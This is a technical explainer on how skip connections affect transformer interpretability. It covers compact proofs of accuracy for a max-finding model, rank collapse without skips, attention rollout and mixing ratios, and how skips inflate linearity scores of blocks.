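A heat map of one model's direct path shows mostly vertical bands because the path raises the logits of larger numbers, which are more likely to be the maximum, whatever the last token is. The path also slightly raises the logit of the last token. The skip therefore acts mainly as a fixed bias on the output, even though it carries a different vector for each last token.

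### When a path cannot change the answer

Comparing 2.54 with 21.7 is suggestive, but the head's lead is not always 21.7. Let $h_j$ be the head's contribution to the logit of answer $j$, and $s_j$ the direct path's. Let $c$ be the answer with the highest $h$. Two quantities decide whether the direct path can matter:

$$m = h_c - \max_{j \neq c} h_j \qquad\qquad d = \max_{j \neq c}\,(s_j - s_c)$$

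The margin $m$ is the lead that $c$ has without the direct path, and $d$ is the most ground that any rival can gain from that path. If $d < m$, the model gives the same answer with or without the path. To prove this, take any rival $j$ and compare the full logits:

$$(h_c + s_c) - (h_j + s_j) = (h_c - h_j) - (s_j - s_c) \;\ge\; m - d \;>\; 0$$

So $c$ still has the largest logit when the path is present. The same argument works for any term that adds directly to the logits. To guarantee the result for a set of inputs, a researcher needs $d < m$ on each of them.

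Only differences between logits affect the answer, so a path that adds 100 to every logit has $d = 0$ and can't change any answer. If no entry of $s$ is larger than $B$ in absolute value, $d$ is at most $2B$, because the path could raise a rival by $B$ and lower $c$ by the same amount. With $B = 2.54$, $d$ is at most about 5.1.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When $d$ exceeds $m$, the path may still favour the right answer, or raise a wrong answer that is too far behind to win. The condition also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so the loss can still change.

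### How much room the averages leave

The published averages are enough for a rough illustration. Suppose that every number is copied with the same gap $g$ over all others, and let $t$ be the largest number in the sequence. If the other three tokens are all much smaller, $t$ gets nearly all the attention and the margin is close to $g$. If they are all $t-1$, they receive three shares of attention against 3.44 for $t$, and the margin shrinks to

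$$m = g\,\frac{3.44 - 3}{3.44 + 3} \approx 0.07\,g$$

The table gives this calculation for four kinds of sequence, using both the average gap of 21.7 and a gap of 7, because some wrong answers are closer to the right one than the average. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, attending to the maximum typically puts the nearest wrong answer only about 7 below the right one.

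| The three other tokens | Attention on $t$ | Margin if $g$ = 21.7 | Margin if $g$ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All much smaller | 100% | 21.7 | 7.0 |
| One $t-1$, two much smaller | 77% | 11.9 | 3.8 |
| Two $t-1$, one much smaller | 63% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Three $t-1$ | 53% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With the average gap, only the bottom row falls below 5.1, and just 252 of the 16.8 million sequences have that form. With a gap of 7, only the top row is safe. The real models must lie between these cases and vary from number to number. Based on the averages alone, the head would get every sequence right, but a real model gets thousands wrong.

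The 5.1 is uncertain too. According to the heat map's caption, the direct path's values are about a twentieth of the typical OV gap, which would make them close to 1, so 2.54 may be closer to a maximum than an average. If it is an average, some entries are larger and the limit has to rise.

### Proof as worst-case ablation

To avoid relying on averages, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that compute a number from a model's weights, and they proved that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. They measured a proof's length by how many operations the program needs. The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. A shorter proof has to skip some of that work and still cover every sequence.

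These proofs use "pessimal ablation", which replaces a component with whichever allowed value does the most damage, rather than with zeros, an average or a random sample. If the model still gives the right answer, it would also do so with any other allowed value.

The "cubic" proof, named for how the computation it requires grows with the vocabulary, uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. If the model is right when the remaining positions all hold 20 and when they all hold 30, then, apart from some complications about position, it is also right for any mixture of the two. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last token and one other.

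For each of these, the program adds the most that a wrong answer could gain on the correct one through the head to the most that one could gain through the direct path. It computes the direct path's part exactly for each pair of last token and maximum. But it chooses the two worst cases separately, so it may combine the head's contribution to 49 with the direct path's contribution to 63, although no single wrong answer gets both. Shortcuts like this make the certified accuracy, 0.9531, lower than the true accuracy, 0.9992.

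The sub-cubic proof is shorter still and cannot examine every combination of three numbers. It counts a sequence as wrong if another number is too close to the maximum. This rule alone counts about 6.9% of sequences as wrong in the model examined most closely. For the direct path, the proof uses the spread, the highest logit minus the lowest for a given last token. The spread is never smaller than $d$.

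Using the full spread wastes what the heat map showed, that the direct path is nearly the same for every last token. Gross and colleagues therefore split it into its average over last tokens and a remainder:

$$s_{q,j} = \bar{s}_j + r_{q,j}$$

where $q$ is the last token. The program adds the average to the other logits exactly and takes the worst case only for the remainder. This split, which they also applied to the attention weights, doubled the certified accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702.

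| Proof | Treatment of the direct path | Certified accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Run as it is | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | Exact for each last token and maximum | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | Exact average, worst-case remainder | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic without averages | Worst-case spread | 0.349 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank direct path | Limit from row differences | 0.633 | 2²¹ |
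| The same, "SVD only" | Apparently a limit from singular values | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ |

All these figures describe the model with its skip in place, but the sub-cubic proofs also imply that the model would still answer correctly without it on every certified sequence whose four numbers are not all equal. Gross and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from how the program adds its terms. For each such sequence, the program shows that even the strongest rival stays behind the right answer after gaining the whole spread. A spread is never negative, so removing it can't help the rival.

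In the version without averages, removing the spread leaves only the head, so the average model must answer at least 34.9% of sequences correctly with its direct path set to zero. In the version with averages, removing the spread leaves the head and the average direct path, so the model must answer at least 70.2% correctly with the path replaced by its mean. Ablating the models would probably give much higher accuracies. The cubic proof does not guarantee a minimum accuracy under these ablations because it counts the direct path's contribution wherever the path favours the right answer.

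### How a small path can ruin a bound

The last two rows of the table differ from the 0.702 proof only in how they treat the direct path. The direct path's logits form a matrix that is the product of a 64 × 32 matrix and a 32 × 64 matrix. Multiplying these takes little compute here but much more as the vocabulary grows, so Gross and colleagues looked for ways to bound the spread without multiplying them in full.

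The more successful way works on one coordinate of the residual stream at a time. If $x$ is the last token's vector and $W$ is the unembedding matrix, then

$$\max_{i,j}\,(s_i - s_j) \;\le\; \sum_k |x_k|\, \max_{i,j}\,(W_{ik} - W_{jk})$$

The right-hand side uses the worst pair of answers for each of the 32 coordinates separately, whereas in the model the same pair applies to all of them. This reduces the certified accuracy from 0.702 to 0.633.

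The paper does not explicitly define "SVD only". Its other descriptions suggest that this version removes the strongest pattern in the matrix and bounds the remainder using its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector. If that factor is $\sigma$, two entries in the same row of the remainder can differ by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. This bound is valid, but it allows for the worst possible vector, which may be very different from any token's vector.

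The certified accuracy then falls to 3.38 × 10⁻⁶, or about 57 sequences. These are almost certainly sequences that repeat a single number, such as 40, 40, 40, 40. The program treats the 64 sequences of this kind separately, using the exact direct path. Copying fails for about seven of the smallest numbers, which leaves 57. For every sequence with at least two different numbers, the estimated effect of the direct path must have been large enough to overturn the answer.

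Every row of the table uses the same models and direct paths, so a certified accuracy near zero shows only that one method of bounding the skip's effect was too loose. It is not evidence about whether the skip matters. A high certified accuracy is much stronger evidence, because it holds however crude the method was.

### Why small errors compound

The paper gives no intermediate figures for the direct path, but it does for a similar problem in the QK circuit, which is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, calculated them exactly, and tried to bound the remainder. Within any row of the leftover product, the entries differ by at most 1.85. Neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 on the same scale, so the true error is at most about a quarter of the gap between them.

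| Method for the leftover QK error | Limit | In steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Measure it directly | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row differences, with some matrices multiplied out | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, one matrix after another | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

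The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is quick to compute, but the bound it gives here allows an error of 390 steps, when the numbers span only 63. Proofs that used the limit of 97 for the QK circuit certified an accuracy of only 0.316, compared with 0.675 for proofs that used tighter limits.

The limits grow because the quick methods ignore signs. Each entry in a product of these four matrices is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If every term had size 1 and a random sign, most would cancel and the total would typically be about 181 in size. A limit based only on the terms' sizes must also cover the case where all the signs agree, which gives 32,768.

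The leftover matrices look like noise. When Gross and colleagues replaced their entries with random ones from the same distribution, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, not far below the 1.85 for the original matrices. But they found no quick way to prove that the errors cancel without multiplying out the matrices.

Dropping skips is harder to justify in a deeper model. In a one-layer model, the direct path adds directly to the logits, so comparing $d$ with $m$ is enough. With more layers, dropping a skip also changes the input to every later sublayer, and a guarantee has to account for that change in each of them. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise does not build up across layers.

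### Larger inputs and later work

A bound can cover every input even when sequences are too long to test exhaustively. Gross and colleagues trained further models to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. The cubic proof certified average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, each in under two minutes. Checking every sequence of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3, so an ablation could cover only a tiny sample of them.

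One response to compounding errors is to change the model. In *40*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Gross told Filan (2025) about projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise that does nothing. This would make an unimportant path easier to bound, but the proof would then apply to the altered model. Gross expects more trouble from signals that are noise in one place but useful elsewhere, because training can't simply remove them. A skip connection often carries such signals, since many sublayers read the same stream.

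The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, prefers to give up the guarantee. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs won't scale to large networks because they must cover every possible interaction between components, including accidental ones. ARC proposes assuming that errors are unrelated until someone finds a pattern in them. For the same kind of model, it followed the cubic proof but estimated the error terms instead of taking their worst case, and came much closer to the true accuracy. Such an estimate could support dropping a skip that looks like noise, but it could be wrong if the skip contains a pattern that nobody has noticed.

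For the modular addition models of Yip and colleagues, the margin condition could give the missing bound on the MLP skip with fairly little computation. Attention is constant in these models, so the skip adds to the logits a fixed term plus one term for each of the two numbers being added. The terms for the two numbers come from the same 59 × 59 table, and the largest differences in that table limit the skip's effect on any question.

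*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to a general method for certifying omissions. It uses neural network verification software to find circuits that provably agree with the full model. One of its guarantees holds across a continuous range of replacement values for the omitted parts. For a skip connection, a guarantee like this would cover every replacement in the range, so nobody would have to choose between zeros, an average and a random sample. The experiments used vision models, where the method's circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits from standard discovery methods.

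## Attention analysed without its skip connections

In a stack of several attention layers, dropping the skip connections changes the input to every layer after the first. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proved that if the stack also has no MLPs and its weights are small enough, the vectors at all positions become nearly identical within a few layers. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one. An analysis that drops the skips from a deep stack may therefore describe a network that can't distinguish its tokens.

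### Two tokens and a fixed attention matrix

Suppose there are two tokens, every layer uses the same attention weights, and the value and output matrices do nothing:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the tokens start as $x_1$ and $x_2$, their difference after one layer is

$$(0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2) - (0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2) = 0.3\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two tokens by 0.3, so after six layers only 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%, of it remains. By then both tokens are almost exactly $\tfrac{4}{7}x_1 + \tfrac{3}{7}x_2$.

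A skip connection turns $A$ into $I + A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Dividing by two makes each row sum to one again and changes only the overall scale. With $(I + A)/2$, each layer multiplies the difference between the tokens by 0.65, so 7.5% remains after six layers. The tokens still converge, but about 100 times as much of their difference remains as without the skip connection.

The skip does not always help keep tokens distinct. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) gives the example of two tokens that attend only to each other. Attention alone swaps their vectors at every layer and never brings them closer, while averaging with the skip makes them identical after one layer. If attention has weight $a$ and the skip has weight $1-a$, and attention alone multiplies the largest difference between tokens by $k$, then the combination multiplies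 it by at most $(1-a) + ak$. Rola proved that the factor reaches this limit only if, for some pair of tokens whose attention weights differ most, each attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. The matrix $A$ above meets this condition, but the two-token example does not.

### Why real attention collapses faster

A real model computes its attention weights from the tokens, so the matrix changes as they converge. Dong and colleagues split the token matrix into a part that is the same for every token and a remainder $R$, which holds the differences:

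$$X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + R$$

They call $R$ the "residual", which has nothing to do with the residual connection. A softmax ignores any amount added to all the scores in a row. The scores that can make one token's attention weights differ from another's are therefore

$$\frac{R\, W_{QK}\, R^\top}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices and $d_{qk}$ is their inner dimension. $R$ appears twice, so halving the differences between tokens divides these scores by four. The attention weights then act on $R$ once more, which makes the new differences roughly proportional to the cube of the old ones.

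In the two-token example, the factor of 0.3 would shrink with the square of the remaining difference. A difference of 1 would fall to 0.3 after one layer, 0.0081 after two and 0.00000016 after three. With the fixed matrix, it would be 0.027 after three layers.

For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, the theorem is

$$\|R_L\| \;\le\; c^{\,(3^L-1)/2}\, \|R_0\|^{3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}$$

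Here $\beta$ bounds the size of each head's weights. Dong and colleagues call the convergence doubly exponential because the number of layers appears in an exponent of an exponent. The right-hand side equals $(\sqrt{c}\,\|R_0\|)^{3^L} / \sqrt{c}$, so it shrinks with depth only if $\sqrt{c}\,\|R_0\|$ is below 1. If that product is 0.9, raising it to the power $3^L$ gives 0.06 after three layers and 0.0002 after four. If it is 1.1, the bound grows with every layer and doesn't guarantee collapse. The theorem therefore covers small weights, or tokens that are already similar, although Dong and colleagues observed collapse well outside this range.

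*Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) analyses how the scale of the query and key weights affects untrained transformers with very long inputs. Below a critical scale, attention is nearly uniform, and one layer without a skip connection makes all token vectors point in the same direction. Above it, each token attends to a few arbitrary others, which preserves some differences between tokens but makes training unstable. The theory gives the minimum skip strength that a model of a given depth needs. In experiments, 60-layer BERT-style models initialised in either of the bad regimes failed to train.

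### Why short paths dominate

Dong and colleagues explain the effect of skips by writing a stack of attention layers as a sum over paths. At each layer, a path goes through one head or takes the skip:

$$X_L = \sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L} \big(P_{h_L} \cdots P_{h_1}\big)\, X_0\, \big(W_{h_1} \cdots W_{h_L}\big)$$

The matrices $P$ contain attention weights and mix tokens, while the matrices $W$ combine a head's value and output weights and act on each token separately. Both are the identity for a skip connection. Every path passes through all $L$ attention layers unless skip connections let it bypass some, in which case $\binom{L}{l} H^l$ paths pass through exactly $l$ layers, including one path that passes through none ($l = 0$).

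In the two-token example, multiplying out $\big((I+A)/2\big)^6$ gives 64 paths. A path through $l$ layers of attention preserves $0.3^l$ of the difference, so short paths preserve much more of it than long ones.

| Attention layers on the path | Number of paths | Share of the surviving difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21% |
| 1 | 6 | 37% |
| 2 | 15 | 28% |
| 3 | 20 | 11% |
| 4 | 15 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.3% |
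| 6 | 1 | 0.02% |

About a third of the paths go through at most two layers of attention, and these paths carry 86% of the surviving difference. Short paths are a tiny minority in a model with many heads. BERT-base, for example, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and fewer than two in every 100 million of its paths go through three or fewer attention layers.

Dong and colleagues inferred from their theorem that a transformer with skip connections behaves like a collection of shallow networks. The theorem supports this only loosely. Its cubic rate requires each layer to compute its attention weights from tokens that have already converged. But in a model with skip connections, even the longest path uses weights computed from the full residual stream, where the tokens still differ. Differences between tokens should therefore shrink more slowly along long paths, as in the fixed-matrix example.

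Their experiment provides more direct evidence. They trained small six-layer transformers to memorise random labels for 500 sentences, to sort letters, and to find which of ten points lie on the outer boundary of the set. They computed the output from randomly chosen paths of a single length. Paths through one attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. The direct path, which skips every attention layer, was useless by itself, probably because all three tasks require information from other positions. Because the experiment tests each length separately, it can't rule out that long paths make useful corrections to the output of short ones.

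*Transforming Rank* (2026) describes a trade-off for feedforward layers that depends on how large the skip is relative to the layer's output. If the skip is too weak, rank collapses, and if it is too strong, the deep network behaves like a collection of shallow ones.

### Removing skips from trained encoders

To test the theory on full-sized models, Dong and colleagues removed the skips from the pretrained language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. They ran each model on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies and measured the size of $R$ relative to the whole token matrix after every layer. Without skips, the tokens converged rapidly in all three models, whether trained or untrained.

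Keeping the MLPs did not seem to slow the collapse, although the theory predicts that they do so by stretching the differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues cautioned that this result does not show what MLPs do in a normal transformer, because removing the skips gives them inputs very unlike those they received in training. They expected a retrained network to collapse more slowly. The same objection applies to the attention layers, whose weights were also trained with the skips in place. In Li and Janson's terms, the experiment mixes deletion with spoofing.

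They also argued that layer normalisation makes no difference. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) cites a later proof that it can prevent or reduce the collapse.

In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) trained language models of 12 and 24 blocks, with MLPs and normalisation. They gradually reduced the strength of every skip from 1 to 0.02 over 1,500 training steps, to give the rest of the network time to adapt. The tokens collapsed only when the strength reached 0.02 to 0.03. The loss rose to between 7.55 and 7.63, about the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency alone. Attention became almost uniform, as the theory predicts for similar tokens.

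With each skip connection scaled by 0.1, all the networks still kept their tokens distinct. The 12-block models have 24 consecutive skips, so the direct path multiplied the embedding by 10⁻²⁴. Networks can evidently avoid collapse without a usable direct path from embedding to output, as long as part of each sublayer's input reaches the next.

When Hofmann and Mäder gradually restored the skip connections, the tokens became distinct again only once the connections were at least 12 times as strong as when the collapse had begun. In the collapsed state, the query and key weights had received almost no gradient, because changing which tokens are attended to has no effect if all tokens are the same. The recovered networks finished with losses 0.21 to 0.56 above those of networks that had not collapsed. Networks designed and trained without skip connections, such as those in *Cutting the Skip*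 (2025), are a separate case.

Skip connections do not guarantee that tokens stay distinct however deep the network is. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes experiments that repeatedly fed the final-layer output of GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B back into the first layer. The tokens still converged with the skips in place. Dong and colleagues proved only that, with skips, some choices of weights avoid collapse at every depth. Their simplest example sets all value matrices to zero, so attention adds nothing and the skips carry the input through unchanged.

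### Multiplying attention maps

A natural way to trace which input tokens influence an output is to multiply the attention maps of successive layers. Without skip connections, the product soon has nearly the same input weights for every output position. In the two-token example, the first input's weight after six layers is 0.5717 for one output token and 0.5710 for the other. With the skip connections included, the weights are 0.604 and 0.528.

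Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, therefore added the skip to each map before multiplying. Their method, attention rollout, averages the attention weights over heads and computes

$$\tilde A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \text{Rollout} = \tilde A_L \cdots \tilde A_1$$

The fixed weight of one half comes from writing a layer as $X + AX = (I + A)X$ and rescaling the rows of $I + A$ to sum to one. This weighting assumes that attention and the skip connection contribute equally at every layer, and it leaves out the value matrices, MLPs and normalisation.

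"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. The test replaced one word at a time with an unknown token in each of 2,000 sentences and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the final layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment model based on DistilBERT, the paper compared both methods with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Neither test shows how much including the skip connection helps, because rollout was compared with a single layer's attention, not with a product of attention maps that left the skip out.

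Leaving out the skip distorts the result further in models that read from left to right. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives how much each position influences the last token in an untrained model, where every token attends equally to itself and all earlier ones. For six attention layers without the skip, its formula assigns 97% of the influence to the first tenth of the text and virtually none to the last token. If the skip has a weight of one half, the first tenth's share falls to 56%, and the direct path gives the last token 1.6%. Abnar and Zuidema warned earlier that rollout favours early tokens in left-to-right models unless researchers correct for how many positions each token can attend to.

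### Measuring the skip's real share

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, replaced the assumed half with a measurement. They split each attention block's output exactly into one vector that comes from other tokens and another that comes from the token itself, through the skip or through attention to itself. They then compared the lengths of the two vectors:

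$$r = \frac{\|\text{from other tokens}\|}{\|\text{from other tokens}\| + \|\text{from the token itself}\|}$$

The table gives the average ratio on Wikipedia text, along with what other ways of measuring would give.

| What the measurement includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the attention vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and a fixed half for the skip (rollout) | 48.6% | 47.9% |
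| Lengths, with the skip | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with the skip and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Other tokens thus contribute far less than rollout assumes. Kobayashi and colleagues found that attention in the larger BERT models shrinks the vectors it reads and often gives high weights to short vectors. BERT normalises after the residual addition, and the learned scaling in that step reduces attention's share further. The share ranges from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens in BERT-base. It is higher than average in the middle and later layers for masked words, which the model has to infer from context.

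The choice of weight makes a large difference over many layers. If attention has a weight of 0.19, which is close to the measured ratio for BERT-base, instead of 0.5, the two-token example preserves 42% of the original difference after six layers instead of 7.5%. Over BERT-base's 12 layers, the direct path's weight rises from 0.02% to about 8%. These figures treat vector lengths as if they were weights and leave out the MLPs, so they show how sensitive rollout is to the assumed weight of 0.5 but don't provide a better estimate.

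Attention can be important even when its mixing ratio is low, because even a short vector can change the output a great deal. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that low ratios may explain why other researchers could make many heads' attention patterns uniform with little loss in performance.

Newer measurements suggest that no single weight would suit every layer or model. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the updates' contribution relative to the residual stream is fairly steady in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, then drops sharply, especially for attention, and rises again in the last few layers. *Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance* (2026) applies the mixing ratio to recommendation models to explain why they rely so heavily on the last item a user chose.

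In vision models, the skip can make even a single attention map misleading. These models divide an image into patches and often add a [CLS] token, whose final vector represents the whole image. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) compared the normal [CLS] output of DINOv2, a family of vision models, with versions computed from the patches alone or from the skip alone. In the larger models, the output came mainly from the skip, so the patches that [CLS] attends to in the layer that produces this output may not be the ones that determined it.

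### A predicted collapse that does not happen

Rollout includes the skip, but its product can still become nearly rank one. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between a matrix's two most dissimilar rows. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no overlap. For the two-token matrices, the coefficients are the same as the shrinkage factors, 0.3 and 0.65.

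Biccari and colleagues trained transformers of different depths to predict people's age from 72 blood measurements and similar variables. The coefficient of the rollout matrix fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0000015 with 20, while the models explained about 69% of the variance in age at every depth. According to rollout, all 72 tokens in the deepest model end up with practically the same mixture of inputs. This is compatible with the steady accuracy, because the models average their tokens before predicting and so may not need distinct ones. Biccari and colleagues treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not as a faithful account of what determines the prediction.

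DINOv2 is a better test because many of its uses depend on distinct patches. Rola averaged the 24-layer version's rollout matrices over 512 images and found a rollout coefficient of 0.0022, so rollout predicts that the patches become almost interchangeable. Yet the model's patch vectors work well for labelling individual pixels and estimating their depth, which would be impossible if the patches had merged.

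Rola concluded that the patches stay distinct because of parts of the network that rollout leaves out. These include the value matrices, the MLPs, the normalisation and the true weight of the skip connection. Rollout fixes that weight at one half, whereas DINOv2 multiplies each sublayer's output by learned scales. The measurements do not show which of these parts matters most.

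## Layers that look linear because of the skip connection

Leaving the skip connections out of a stack of attention layers makes its tokens look more alike than they are, but including a skip connection can make a block look more linear than it is. If blocks were linear, each would amount to a single matrix, and researchers could analyze a language model by multiplying matrices, without having to handle every nonlinear function. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) reported that the blocks of GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other models that predict the next token are nearly linear, scoring about 0.99 on a scale where 1 means perfectly linear. Subtracting the skip connection's contribution lowered the scores markedly.

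### What the linearity score measures

For a given block, let each row of $X$ be the stream vector that enters the block for one token, and each row of $Y$ the vector that leaves it. Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the average row from each matrix, scaled both to a Frobenius norm of one, and looked for the matrix $A$ that best turns the first into the second:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \min_A \|\tilde X A - \tilde Y\|^2$$

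This is the share of the output's variance that a linear function of the input can explain. It is 1 if some matrix reproduces the output exactly, and 0 if no matrix does better than predicting the average.

The output is the input plus the block's update, so $Y = X + F$. Apart from scaling, the identity matrix is one possible choice of $A$, and it leaves an error of exactly $F$. The best matrix can't do worse, which gives

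$$\text{score} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\|F\|^2}{\|Y\|^2}$$

An update one tenth as long as the output therefore guarantees a score of 0.99, even if the block adds random noise.

The bound extends to an exact formula. If $A = I + B$, the error $XA - Y$ becomes $XB - F$, so finding the best matrix for the output is the same problem as finding the best matrix $B$ for the update. With $s_Y$ for the score of the output and $s_F$ for the score of the update alone,

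$$1 - s_Y = \frac{\|F\|^2}{\|Y\|^2}\,(1 - s_F)$$

When the update is a tenth as long as the output, the linearity score is 1 if the update is perfectly linear and still 0.99 if no matrix can predict it. A high score therefore means that the stream changes either very little or linearly, but doesn't show which. A low score is more informative because it requires an update that is both long and nonlinear.

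Razzhigaev and colleagues attributed their result partly to the skip connection. They found that each block added a vector that was very short compared with the stream, and that vectors from neighbouring layers pointed in nearly the same direction.

### Why the updates are so short

The residual stream in a pre-norm model grows with depth, while all sublayers write updates of about the same length at the start of training. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* points out that most models train with weight decay, which penalises large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, the stream's length grew rapidly with depth while the updates grew more slowly. The cosine similarity between the streams at neighbouring layers was often close to 1.

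Depth alone can produce a high linearity score. Suppose the embedding and every block's update have the same length and are mutually orthogonal. After $\ell$ blocks, the stream's squared length is $\ell + 1$ times that of one update, so the score of block $\ell$ is at least $1 - 1/(\ell+1)$, whatever the blocks compute. This bound is 0.90 for the ninth block and 0.97 for the 31st.

Small updates also add up across layers. If each of 32 updates is a tenth as long as the stream it produces and at right angles to everything before it, together they supply $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or 28%, of the final stream's squared length. Every block could therefore score 0.99 while the model as a whole was much further from linear.

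Real updates are not at right angles to the stream. In the first half of Llama 3.1 70B they mostly point against it, which erases information, and in the second half they mostly reinforce what the stream already contains.

### What the last one percent can contain

A score of 0.99 leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, which sounds negligible. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, measured how much GPT-2 depends on such a small share. The stream has 768 dimensions, but two of them held 90% of its variance after block 3. Salfati kept only the directions with the most variance between blocks 3 and 8 and deleted the rest:

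| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Deleting about 1% of the variance made perplexity 11 times as high. The table doesn't predict how much a linear replacement would raise perplexity, because a linear fit would miss a different 1% and Salfati deleted directions at several blocks. But it does show that we can't assume 99% of the variance contains 99% of the information needed for prediction.

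The errors are also uneven across tokens. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, Razzhigaev and colleagues found a long tail of tokens for which the best matrix had large errors. They hypothesize that rare features on a few tokens trigger strongly nonlinear processing that matters a great deal to the model's behaviour. The score can't test this because it averages over all tokens.

Another of their experiments shows why it helps to keep the two scores separate. They pretrained small Mistral-style models with a penalty that pulled the stream vectors of neighbouring layers towards the same direction. The updates became less linear, not more as one might expect, and the larger model's average score on the SuperGLUE language benchmark rose from 43.3 to 46.1. Razzhigaev and colleagues called the outcome contradictory and guessed that the model makes up for the reduced variation with more nonlinear processing.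 The formula above removes the contradiction, because a shorter update raises $s_Y$, so the stream can look smoother from layer to layer while $s_F$ falls. It doesn't explain why the updates became less linear.

### Fitting a matrix to the update alone

Salfati fitted a matrix to each block's update, $Y - X$, so that the skip connection would not affect the score. The fit explained about 95% of the variance in every GPT-2 block that the paper lists. In Mistral 7B, it explained 17% in the first block, 58% in the middle and 93% in the last. Salfati concluded that early blocks build features nonlinearly and late blocks refine them almost linearly.

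*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) found no such trend. Whipp fitted a matrix to the output of each MLP in three small models and tested the fit on new text. In GPT-2, the fit explained 99.6% of the variance for the MLP in the third block, 22% in the ninth and 71% in the last. Pythia-160m has the same size and activation function as GPT-2, but its nearly linear MLPs were in different blocks, so the pattern seems to come from training rather than architecture.

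The two results for GPT-2 are hard to compare because Salfati's blocks include attention and the reported fits come from calibration text. Salfati's formula also does not subtract the average update, so a large constant part of the update would count as explained variance.

A high fit to the update can mislead in the same way as a high fit to the output. For the MLP with the 99.6% fit, the median output feature had an R² of only 0.16. One direction with very high variance accounted for nearly all of the fit, just as the long stream vector does when the skip is included.

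Whipp then put the fitted matrices into the running models, one at a time, with the skip connection in place. The fit predicted the damage poorly:

| MLP replaced by a matrix | R² | Median R² per feature | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first block | 0.79 | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, second block | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, first block | 0.92 | 0.89 | 52 |
| llama-160m, first block | 0.96 | 0.68 | 76 |
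| TinyLlama 1.1B, two blocks | 0.04 to 0.07 | below 0 | 2.9 to 5.1 |

The first block of llama-160m is almost linear by this measure, yet replacing its MLP nearly tripled the model's perplexity of 41. Whipp attributes the increase to the rest of the network being very sensitive to small errors early on.

TinyLlama shows the opposite. Replacing an MLP with a matrix that explains only 5% of the variance did little damage, though Whipp treats this result as only a rough indication. Such a matrix outputs little more than the MLP's average, so the replacement is close to a mean ablation. The model kept working because the skip connection still carried the stream past the MLP and the other layers were intact. A replacement that does little damage therefore doesn't show that the MLP was linear, and may only show that the model can do without most of what that MLP adds.

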